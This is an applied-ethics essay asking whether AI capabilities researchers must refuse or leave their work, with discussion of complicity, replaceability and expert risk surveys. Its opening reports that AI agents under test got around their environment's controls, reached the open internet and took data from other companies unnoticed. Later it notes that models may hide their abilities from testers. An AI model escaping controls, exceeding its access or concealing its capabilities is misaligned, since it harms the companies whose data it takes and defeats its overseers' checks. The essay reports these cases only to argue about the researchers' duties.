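# Whether AI researchers must refuse or leave capabilities work, and whether that asks too much of them

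## The choice facing capabilities researchers, and the terms of the argument

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, rather than to make them safer. Some people who do this work believe it may end in a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Their belief raises a question in applied ethics about whether they must refuse the work or leave the companies that pay for it, and a further question about whether such a duty would demand more of them than morality reasonably can.

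The matter became urgent in the summer of 2026. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around the controls on their test environment and took data from two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet and that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

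According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), more than 1,250 AI researchers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about slowing development, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of capabilities work there and at OpenAI.

### The work and the people who do it

At a frontier company (one that trains the most capable general AI systems of its day), the work starts with pretraining, in which a large neural network is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Researchers decide what goes into the collection, how to build the network and how big to make it, often by trying things on small models and extrapolating. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic check scores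 each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Both stages need infrastructure engineers, who keep thousands of chips working together for weeks at a time. Before a release, other staff evaluate whether the new model beats the old one at the things customers pay for.

The definition classifies work by its main effect, so some cases are unclear. Training a model to follow instructions makes it better behaved and also easier to sell. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is safety work if the company uses the result to hold the model back, but closer to product development if the company uses it in advertising. Still, companies seem to draw roughly the same line themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI research has been automated, suggests comparing productivity gains between safety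 teams and pre-training teams, which is possible only if the teams are separate.

The question mainly concerns research scientists and engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other firms. University researchers also contribute when they publish methods that companies adopt, but their contribution to any given model is hard to trace, so the moral argument is clearest for company employees.

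### Four responses

Ruth, an imagined researcher, has worked on pretraining at a frontier company for five years, choosing and filtering the data for its largest models. She has come to believe there is about a one in ten chance that the systems her company intends to build will kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Her manager now asks her to lead the data work for a far larger model, the company's next.

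Ruth *refuses* if she declines that project on moral grounds, whether or not the company then dismisses her. A graduate who turns down the company's job offer for the same reason also refuses. People outside the industry can set themselves the same limit. The software designer Matuschak (2023) wrote in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, an essay about his own conduct, that he "wouldn't feel comfortable working on AI capabilities directly".

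She *leaves* if she resigns, whether or not she makes her reasons public. Either way, the company loses a skilled worker until it hires a replacement. If she makes her reasons public, outsiders also learn them, and she may find it harder to get another job in the industry. She *changes her work* if she moves to something safer, such as a job on the company's own safety team or at a government institute that tests models. She attempts *reform from within* if she stays in order to change what the company does, for instance by pressing it to promise in writing that it will halt training when a model fails certain tests.

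Some of these options are easy to combine. Ruth can leave and change her work in one step by joining an outside safety group. She can also refuse to work on the new model while campaigning inside the company, although it is hard to know beforehand whether refusing would lend the campaign weight or lose her the standing it needs. Leaving rules out reform from within. Reform without refusal is the awkward combination. If Ruth leads the data work so that she can be present when the company decides about the launch, she certainly contributes to the danger and can only hope to influence it. A silent resignation would end her contribution but may leave the company unchanged.

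### The moral terms

Ruth has to worry about both her own part in a harm and the harm itself. Philosophers distinguish negative duties, which are duties not to harm or contribute to harm, from positive duties to help, protect or prevent harm. If her data work counts as contributing to a catastrophe, a negative duty requires her to stop. A positive duty requires her to make the catastrophe less likely, whoever is bringing it about, and she might do that better by staying. Many moral philosophers think negative duties are stricter. For example, it is plainly wrong to break a stranger's leg to save yourself a thousand pounds, but on most views it is at least sometimes permissible to keep a thousand pounds that would have paid for a stranger's operation. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, deny that the distinction matters in itself.

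A duty can also be real even when other considerations outweigh it. A duty that can be outweighed is usually called *pro tanto*. Ruth has a pro tanto duty to see the next model through, because she promised her team she would. What she must do *all things considered* depends on the weight of everything relevant, including her promise, her family's income and the lives at stake. So two people can agree that Ruth has a pro tanto duty not to contribute and still disagree about whether she must refuse.

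Blame concerns what someone has already done. To blame Ruth for the models she has trained, one has to show that she did wrong freely, and that she either knew the risk and ran it without justification (recklessness) or failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person in her place would have noticed (negligence). Responsibility for the future concerns what someone ought to see to now, and a person can acquire it through her position or abilities without having done anything wrong. Ruth may therefore be blameless for five years of work done in good faith and still be among the people who ought to do something about the sixth year.

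Finally, an act is supererogatory if it is good to do but no duty requires it. Suppose Ruth resigns, gives up shares worth several years' salary and spends her savings on a public campaign. We might admire her and still think she could have done less without wronging anyone. The demandingness objection is the argument that a supposed duty is not real, or is weaker than claimed, because it requires too great a sacrifice from the agent. If the objection succeeds, the act requiring that sacrifice is not a duty and is at most supererogatory.

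People who set themselves a limit do not always say which side of this boundary it falls on. Matuschak resolves not to work on AI applications likely to put people directly out of work until safety nets look much stronger, so he rules out self-driving cars even though they might prevent deaths. He says he is working out his own conduct, not prescribing anyone else's. He tells other technologists only that they ought to think the problem through.

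### How much depends on the size of the risk

None of this gives Ruth a reason to refuse on grounds of catastrophe unless there is a serious risk of one, or she reasonably believes there is. Either can be true without the other. If Ruth mistakes a negligible danger for a large one, her resignation protects nobody, but by staying she would be doing something she believes is reckless. A colleague who has never considered a danger that is in fact large is not reckless, but he may well be negligent.

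Forecasts of the risk vary with the speed of AI progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. The gap matters for capabilities researchers because their job is to make progress rapid. An increase of eight percentage points in the chance of at least 800 million deaths (a tenth of today's population) comes to more than 60 million expected deaths. This estimate should not be taken quite at face value, because the forecasts are guesses about an unprecedented event, the two scenarios differ in more than researchers' efforts, and no single team moves the world from one to the other.

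### What AI researchers believe

Researchers disagree about the risk, and the two largest bodies of evidence appear to contradict each other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that the team believes is the largest of its kind. In June and July 2024 the team wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% (5,318 people) finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came top at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. A further 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want. Karanam, who did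 most of the sorting, reports in a short account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the share naming existential risk was 3% in both academia and industry.

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people, of whom about 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580.

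The two results are compatible. Someone can put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still name disinformation as the biggest worry, because mass disinformation is already here. The London figure shows which concern comes first, but the probability of extinction matters more for Ruth's purposes. That estimate has weaknesses, though. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts' earlier survey treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that its question hid how unsure they were. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complains that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspects that people keen to have their voices heard are more likely to reply. Her suspicion applies to both surveys, since their response rates were at or below 10%.

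The estimates behind the average also vary widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates from well-known researchers ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). In its survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned read more about it.

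The estimates also concern different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a study in which more than 270 experts also gave a figure of 10%, but for the chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if the world adds no further safeguards. A person can accept that figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

Neither large survey covers Ruth's colleagues well. In the London sample 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts warns that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented in its own survey because those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives better evidence, from interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation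 of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Some company staff have since given their views publicly, but they are not a representative sample of their colleagues. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

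There has been little polling since the break-ins. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted frontier development slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. In the far larger AI Impacts survey of late 2024, 34% of researchers said they would feel most optimistic about a faster pace, 34% about a slower one and 29% about the current one.

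Many researchers think the work does great good. In the London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. Tech Brew (2025), whose figures match the survey's, reports that 75% expected better access to education and 57% better access to healthcare. Two thirds of the same respondents also agreed that the makers of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

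Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues go further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), calling extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". The group, which includes a Google vice president, argues that a superintelligent system would depend on people for power, chips and repairs. They also argue that an economy automated enough to do without us is a long way off, and that humans could step in at many points along the way. They suggest that most AI researchers stay in the field because, at some level, they agree. That inference is weak, since Hubinger stays even though his estimate of the risk is above 10%. People who fear the outcome can still stay for the pay, out of habit or in the hope of doing some good from inside.

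If their view of the risk is right, however, Ruth's reason for refusing largely disappears, and the benefits of the work count against refusing. A researcher who could bring better medicine forward by a few years has some positive duty to do so, and some of the harm from her refusal would fall on patients.

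## When contributing to a dangerous project is wrong

The argument that Ruth must stop is that her company is doing something wrong and that she is helping. It has four premises.

1. A frontier company imposes a grave risk on billions of people who have not consented to it.
2. Imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is wrong unless something justifies it.
3. A capabilities researcher knowingly makes a real contribution to the company's project.
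4. Knowingly contributing to a wrong is itself wrong unless something outweighs it.

If all four are true, Ruth ought to stop unless the company can justify the risk or she has a reason strong enough to outweigh her part in it. She might have such a reason even if the company has no good justification, for instance because she is well placed to prevent the launch.

On this argument, imposing the risk is wrong even if no catastrophe happens, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home without hitting anybody.

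### Risking everyone's lives without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk from an AI model, far more lives are at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers. The first and third reasons seem right, but the number of lives at stake is a doubtful one, because a useful AI model also does far more good than saving five minutes.

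Häggström offers one real precedent, the Trinity test of July 1945, which was the first detonation of a nuclear bomb. Some people on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the question "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Similarly, OpenAI judged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and it released the model.

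With the first nuclear test, as with AI, a few insiders decided on everyone's behalf, relying on an analysis that they themselves called incomplete. We now know that the test could not have set the atmosphere on fire, but the people who ordered it did not know this, and we should judge them on what they knew. The cases differ in two ways that make the AI case look worse. The physicists could at least calculate how quickly burning air would lose energy, but there is no such calculation for an AI system that might seize control. The first nuclear test was also a single event, whereas a company that releases one model soon starts training the next.

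Consent matters because people may accept dangers for themselves that nobody else may force on them. A mountain guide, for example, may take a client up a route with a 1% chance of death only if the client agrees to the risk. Häggström concedes that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply to large engineering projects, because no project that affected many people could go ahead if everyone on Earth had a veto. He instead asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In August 2025, he saw no sign of such consent.

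A company could answer that elected governments know what it is doing and have let it continue, but that is weak evidence of consent if voters were never given the choice. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like the race to slow down. Buying a chatbot subscription is even weaker evidence of consent, since a customer cannot accept a risk of extinction for her neighbours.

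### Benefits and rivals

Some risk must be acceptable, or driving would be wrong. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting events that end in a global disaster. But small probabilities matter more when everyone is in danger. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström is wary of basing a moral prohibition on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

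The computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not think the risk of extinction is reason enough to halt AI development if the risk from development as a whole is below 2%, partly because AI might save us from other threats. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 independent releases that each carried a 2% risk. Ruth's estimate of 10% is five times Aaronson's limit.

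Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it, and that their tests cannot show this. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model may hide its abilities from them. Running the model to test it is also dangerous. The break-ins of summer 2026 bear out this last worry.

The company's best defence may be the good it expects to do. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might cure much of what kills them. Suppose, very generously, that it would end all these deaths at once, and that only people alive today count. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, about 0.7% of the world's population, and would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Even on these assumptions, a ten-year delay that removed a one-in-ten chance of extinction would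 save more lives on average than it lost (about 800 million against 600 million). The gap is wider if AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if future generations count too. The case for going ahead is much stronger if the risk is 1%, or if delay would do little to reduce it.

These sums also assume that benefits to some people can justify risks to others who never agreed to them. We do not let doctors test a dangerous drug on unwilling patients, even if the results would save more people than the trial would kill. AI is a little different, because many of those at risk would also gain from better medicine, but they might still want a say in whether to take the risk.

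Some people in the industry may not be aiming to benefit humans. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion article in AI Frontiers, warns that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. It cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Anyone who justified the risk this way would be offering nothing in return to the people exposed to it.

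Another defence is that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Häggström thinks this reasoning helps explain why there are so many AI companies: distrust of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and then xAI. He adds that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He likens part of the companies' behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both would do better if both cooperated.

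The presence of a more reckless rival could justify contributing to a dangerous project, but it is hard to establish that contributing would reduce the risk. Suppose a reckless firm working alone would build the system with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful firm working alone would build it with a 10% chance. If they race, both hurry, and the chances rise to 25% and 18%. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 21.5%, higher than the 20% if the careful firm had stayed out. Other invented numbers would favour racing, but every company has a motive to believe those numbers, and they cannot all be the most careful. Work can also continue after the rival has dropped out. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, which carried on after Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, although the war with Japan was still going on.

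### Whether a small contribution counts

Ruth could accept all this and still say that her own part is too small to matter. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and many more supply the chips, the money and the published research. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on the moral agency of AI developers, examines the excuses associated with this "problem of many hands". Davis, who writes on the responsibility of engineers, rejects the inference that no one is responsible because many people contributed. The size of the team reflects how the work is organised and does not prevent an individual from taking responsibility for the result.

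A researcher can be connected to a harm without being to blame for it. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) describe AI researchers as "implicated" in the harms of AI weapons, meaning that they contribute to a system, or benefit from it, without controlling it. They report an analysis of US military grants which concluded that scientists find moral shelter in the label "basic research" while still being enlisted in a military agenda. But they do not use "implicated" to assign guilt. Premise 4 therefore needs a stronger concept, complicity, and two of the best-known accounts of it differ on who is complicit and why.

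In *Complicity*, the legal philosopher Kutz (2000) argues that, contrary to common assumptions, people can be accountable for a harm even if they made no difference to it or could not control whether it happened. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Some 8,000 airmen took part, and by his account none of them made a difference to the firestorm, so each could say that he had caused nobody's suffering. Kutz still considers them all implicated, because each intended to take part in the raid.

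His Complicity Principle holds that people who intentionally participate in a wrong that others do are accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference" they make (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). Participating means doing one's part towards something that a group does together. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, we can both say that we had a picnic.

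Kutz applies the principle to employees who would rather not think about the larger project. An engineer designs control modules for a big company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working for the company, even if he dislikes the mines. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on a technology that the US Defense Department funds and that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that nobody could make sense of her work without mentioning the goal it serves, and that she cannot really believe what she says.

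Pauer-Studer objects that many people can believe such things about their work, and that self-deception should not excuse them. She asks instead whether an employee's description of her job fits the rules and aims that define the organisation. A pretraining researcher who said she was merely studying language would fail this test even if she were sincere, because the company employs her to make its models more capable.

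Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think Kutz conflates participating with contributing. If you give money to a Boy Scout at your door, you contribute to the troop's project without joining it. On their view, a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrong and knows, or is culpable for not knowing, both that it contributes and that the other's act is wrong. She need not join in or want the wrong to succeed. A person who meets these minimum conditions has "a case to answer", though she may have a good answer.

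Lepora and Goodin are closer to Kutz on causation than they first appear. In a 2017 précis also called *On complicity and compromise*, they require a contribution that is at least potentially causal. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, denies that an accomplice must make an actual difference. He gives the example of US government lawyers whose memoranda eased the way for the torture of detainees, though many of the abuses would probably have happened without the lawyers' approval. He still requires a potential cause, such as a spare set of tools that a burglar might have needed. Lepora and Goodin would count the spare tools too, since they think even a back-up assassin who never fires contributes to the murder.

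The larger difference is that Lepora and Goodin grade complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether a person acted voluntarily and on what she knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility for the robbery, so she isn't to blame. A person who acts freely and knowingly can be to blame just for contributing, even if she hates what the wrongdoer is trying to do.

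The size of the contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They consider the ways the wrong could come about, weight each by its probability, and take the share in which the agent's act is necessary. If Ruth's company could train its next model in two ways, one that relies on her data work (probability 0.6) and one that does not (0.4), her centrality is 0.6. The size of the contribution also depends on how many further steps lie between the act and the wrong, whether anyone can reverse the act, and whether the agent makes the plan or only follows it. In one of their examples, two scientists work on a nuclear bomb. The first helps to plan it, and the second does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but the planner's role is much greater.

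### Four employees

Suppose Ruth's company is wrong to build its next model. How complicit are an engineer in the data centre, a product designer, a cook in the canteen and Ruth herself?

Ruth is the easiest to judge. If she leads the data work, she intends to do her part in building the model, which is enough for Kutz to count her as complicit. By Lepora and Goodin's measure, she scores highly on centrality and knowledge, and she helps to make the plan. They might even find "complicit" too mild and call her a co-principal, their term for someone whose act is part of the wrong itself, because preparing the data is arguably part of building a dangerous model. Shared purpose adds little to the blame of any of the four, because presumably none of them wants a catastrophe.

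The data-centre engineer keeps the chips running while the model trains. If the AI company employs him, Kutz can treat him much like Ruth. But he may work for a cloud firm that rents the same machines to banks and film studios, and then he may not intend to take part in building AI. In *Complicity*, Kutz deals separately with people who help a wrong along without intending to promote it. For Lepora and Goodin, it hardly matters who employs the engineer, because he knows whose model is training and he keeps it going. He contributes less than Ruth does, since he follows other people's plans and the company could probably replace him more easily, but he is very close to the act.

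The designer works on the app customers use to access the model. If she says she only designs the app, she sounds like Miriam, because the app has no purpose without the model and its sales help pay for the next model. Kutz would probably count her as a participant. Where she falls on Lepora and Goodin's scale depends on which of the company's acts is wrong. If it is training, she contributes only through a long chain of sales, profits and chip orders. If it is release, as in Häggström's example of GPT-5, she is much closer to the wrong.

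The cook is the hardest case for Kutz. Making lunch is intelligible without any mention of AI, so by the test he applies to Miriam, the cook is not taking part. Yet his general remarks about employees leave them little room to disown what their company does, and a cook who is proud of working there may well think of herself as part of the mission. It would be strange if her pride made her accountable for a risk to all humanity while another cook, who would happily work anywhere, was not. Lepora and Goodin can treat the two alike. Good lunches may keep researchers at their desks a little longer, but the staff could bring their own, so almost no route to the finished model depends on either cook.

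The graded account gives the more believable answers here. Unlike Kutz's account, it also makes Ruth's blame depend partly on how easily the company could replace her.

### Good intentions and sincere belief

Even Ruth's contribution might be right, all things considered. Lepora and Goodin accept that helping a wrongdoer is sometimes the best thing to do in a bad situation. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Ruth would need to be preventing something comparably bad, and breaking a promise to her team is not nearly that bad. Lepora and Goodin also think that someone in Schindler's position should admit to contributing to a wrong. Pure intentions are good in themselves, but a person who has them has still contributed.

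Many of Ruth's colleagues would say that the work is good, so they are not contributing to a wrong. If they are right, premise 1 or premise 2 is false. If they are mistaken, the work is wrong, but their sincerity may still excuse them from blame.

People who worry about AI have argued online about when this excuse holds. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic objected to a comment that seemed to call AI company staff evil. The researcher believes that working there lowers existential risk on balance, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a very harmful mistake. The researcher argued that people who don't believe such a job does the harm critics fear usually don't violate a moral rule by taking it. Another participant replied that ignorance does not always remove responsibility, and gave the example of someone who works hard for a company that turns out to have been swindling its customers.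 That person ought to help put things right, the participant said, despite having had no idea.

The Anthropic researcher then conceded that one could reasonably accuse many AI company staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this can be a serious moral failing. The researcher and the critic still disagreed about how serious. The researcher thought that most people would fail in the same way by default. The critic answered that most people do not, because they do not take jobs with so much power over others. A third participant compared the AI industry with the tobacco industry and pointed out that AI staff have mostly heard the arguments about extinction, and that their own chief executives acknowledge the danger.

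The critic also appealed to legal rules that make companies pay for harm they did not know they were causing, but these rules prove less than the critic wanted. The law holds manufacturers liable for faulty products without proof of carelessness partly to compensate injured customers, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate. The swindling company is a better example, but it mainly supports a duty to repair the damage once you know about it and does not show that you were to blame beforehand.

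Negligence is the more serious charge. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they "could and should have known", meaning facts they were able to discover and should have put in the time and effort to discover. Employees of frontier companies can hardly claim not to have heard of the risk. Häggström recalls that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the danger at 10 to 25%. A pretraining researcher should look into it much more thoroughly than a cook, because she contributes more and can better follow the technical arguments. Her salary also gives her a reason to find the answer reassuring, so she would do well to consult people with no stake in the company. If she does all this and still thinks the work is safe, she may be mistaken without being negligent.

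The Anthropic researcher has already put a number on the danger, so cannot plead ignorance. The researcher must therefore argue that the likely good outweighs the possible harm, which depends on how large the benefit and harm would be as well as how probable they are. If the work has a 75% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 25% chance of raising it by four, its expected effect is to raise the risk by a quarter of a point, even though it is three times as likely to help as to harm.

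## Whether it matters that someone else would do the work

If Ruth turns down the data work, her manager will probably give it to someone else. She may therefore wonder what refusing would achieve, and whether it would be wrong to accept.

The best-known discussion of this problem is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a 1973 debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to a keener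 man who would push the research along faster. He wants George to take the job partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

### What Williams means by integrity

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. They would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

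Williams's objection is not that utilitarians overlook George's distress, since they could include it in their calculation. He replies that if taking the job really is for the best, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. Williams also doesn't rely on the example George would set for other chemists, because George is too obscure for that to matter.

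Williams is arguing against a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. It holds that if I knowingly allow a worse outcome by choosing not to act, I am responsible for it, even if it comes about through another person's decision. The keener man's plans would therefore determine what George has to do. But George also has commitments of his own, which he may take seriously "at the deepest level, as what his life is about". A utilitarian has to treat them as one source of satisfaction among many, and must drop them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams calls this demand absurd because it would separate George's actions from his own convictions, and in that sense attack his integrity.

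Williams does not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In another of his examples, a captain offers Jim, a traveller, a choice between shooting one of twenty captives and letting a soldier kill all twenty. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denies that this is obvious. Ruth resembles George in that the job would take up years of her life, but far more is at stake in her choice than in Jim's. If her staying made a catastrophe much less likely, it is hard to believe that her integrity would settle whether she should stay.

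The argument also does more to show that George *may* refuse than that he *must*, because a chemist with no objection to such weapons would have no commitment to betray.

### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist can point out that the people whom the weapons might kill have a strong interest in slow research and none in George's integrity. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) accepts Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument, but thinks integrity often gives no reason to refuse a controversial job. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the industry they might join, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because people who work there usually harm the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating much of her salary,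 MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her commitment. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated so that he could fund Karl Marx's research.

Whether this answers Williams depends on what George is committed to. If he wants there to be fewer chemical weapons, he can serve that aim by working slowly in the laboratory. But if he is committed to not making them himself, the keener man's availability doesn't change what the job would require of him. Williams raises a similar doubt when he asks how far Jim's objection to killing people is just an application of an objection to their being killed. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe presumably don't want it to happen, no matter who causes it. If that is Ruth's main concern, she has to consider what her refusal would achieve.

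But George's case for accepting is better than Ruth's in one respect. He would work with less zeal than his rival and so do less harm. Schindler, whom MacAskill also cites, deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Ruth's company wants her to lead the data work because she is good at it, so if she stays and does it well, she probably speeds the project up. Doing it badly on purpose would mean deceiving people who trust her, and she may not keep the job for long.

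### How much harm a departure prevents

MacAskill's basic example is a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, the worker adds only one by taking the job. The same reasoning applies to harm, and we can write the net good of leaving as

h(q − r·q′) + s − v

where q is the researcher's contribution, q′ is the replacement's, r is the chance that the company fills the post, and h is the harm per unit of contribution. The value of the public signal is s, and v is the value of the influence that the researcher gives up inside the company.

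All the numbers here are invented. Let Ruth's contribution (q) be 1 and her replacement's (q′) be 0.9, and suppose the company has a 95% chance of filling the post (r). Then q − r·q′ is 1 − 0.855, or 0.145, so by leaving, Ruth prevents only 14.5% of the harm her work would have done. If the company has just an even chance of replacing her, she prevents 55%. For George, r is 1 and q′ is greater than q. If George would contribute 1 and the keener man 1.2, George's refusal increases the harm by a fifth.

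A small share of a very large harm can still be large. Suppose a year of Ruth's work would add one in a million to the chance that everyone dies, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Leaving would prevent 1,160 of them at r = 0.95 and 4,400 at r = 0.5. So even someone who is quite easy to replace could have a strong reason to leave.

The last two terms can reverse the answer. Suppose Ruth's public resignation would prevent another 500 expected deaths, but her influence inside the company would have prevented 2,000. Leaving then results in 340 more expected deaths than staying if r is 0.95, and 2,900 fewer if r is 0.5. The two choices are equal at r ≈ 0.90. Nobody can estimate the chance of filling a senior research post that precisely, and s and v are even harder to estimate, so Ruth shouldn't put much trust in the total.

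She could at least investigate r. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill founded with Benjamin Todd, helped popularise the replaceability argument but later played it down. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) suggests asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also points out that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. Anyone who wants to be confident that replaceability makes their impact small needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one the organisation had done for doctors.

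People sometimes use a much broader form of the argument, in which the replacement is another country. In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. One commenter asked why this would have "even a shred of efficacy, given that China exists". The existence of Chinese companies has little bearing on whether Ruth's own employer can fill her post, but it may affect h. If a rival would build an equally dangerous system a month later whatever her company did, even closing the company would prevent little harm, and Ruth's share of that would be smaller still. But if the presence of a second developer makes both of them hurry, as in the race described earlier, h could be large.

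### The vacancy the replacement leaves

Ruth's replacement would probably have been doing something else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and a replacement because the replacement also leaves a job that somebody has to fill. He calls this the "Iteration Effect". To find the consequences of a career choice, one has to follow the chain of replacements and count what changes at each step.

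Suppose that if Ruth leaves, her company has a 95% chance of hiring Sam from a rival frontier company, where he already contributes 0.9. If Sam moves, he takes his 0.9 with him, and the rival has a 95% chance of replacing him with someone from outside the industry who contributes 0.8. The industry therefore gains at most this weaker newcomer, and Ruth's departure reduces the two companies' expected total contribution by about 0.28, nearly twice the 0.145 from the simple sum.

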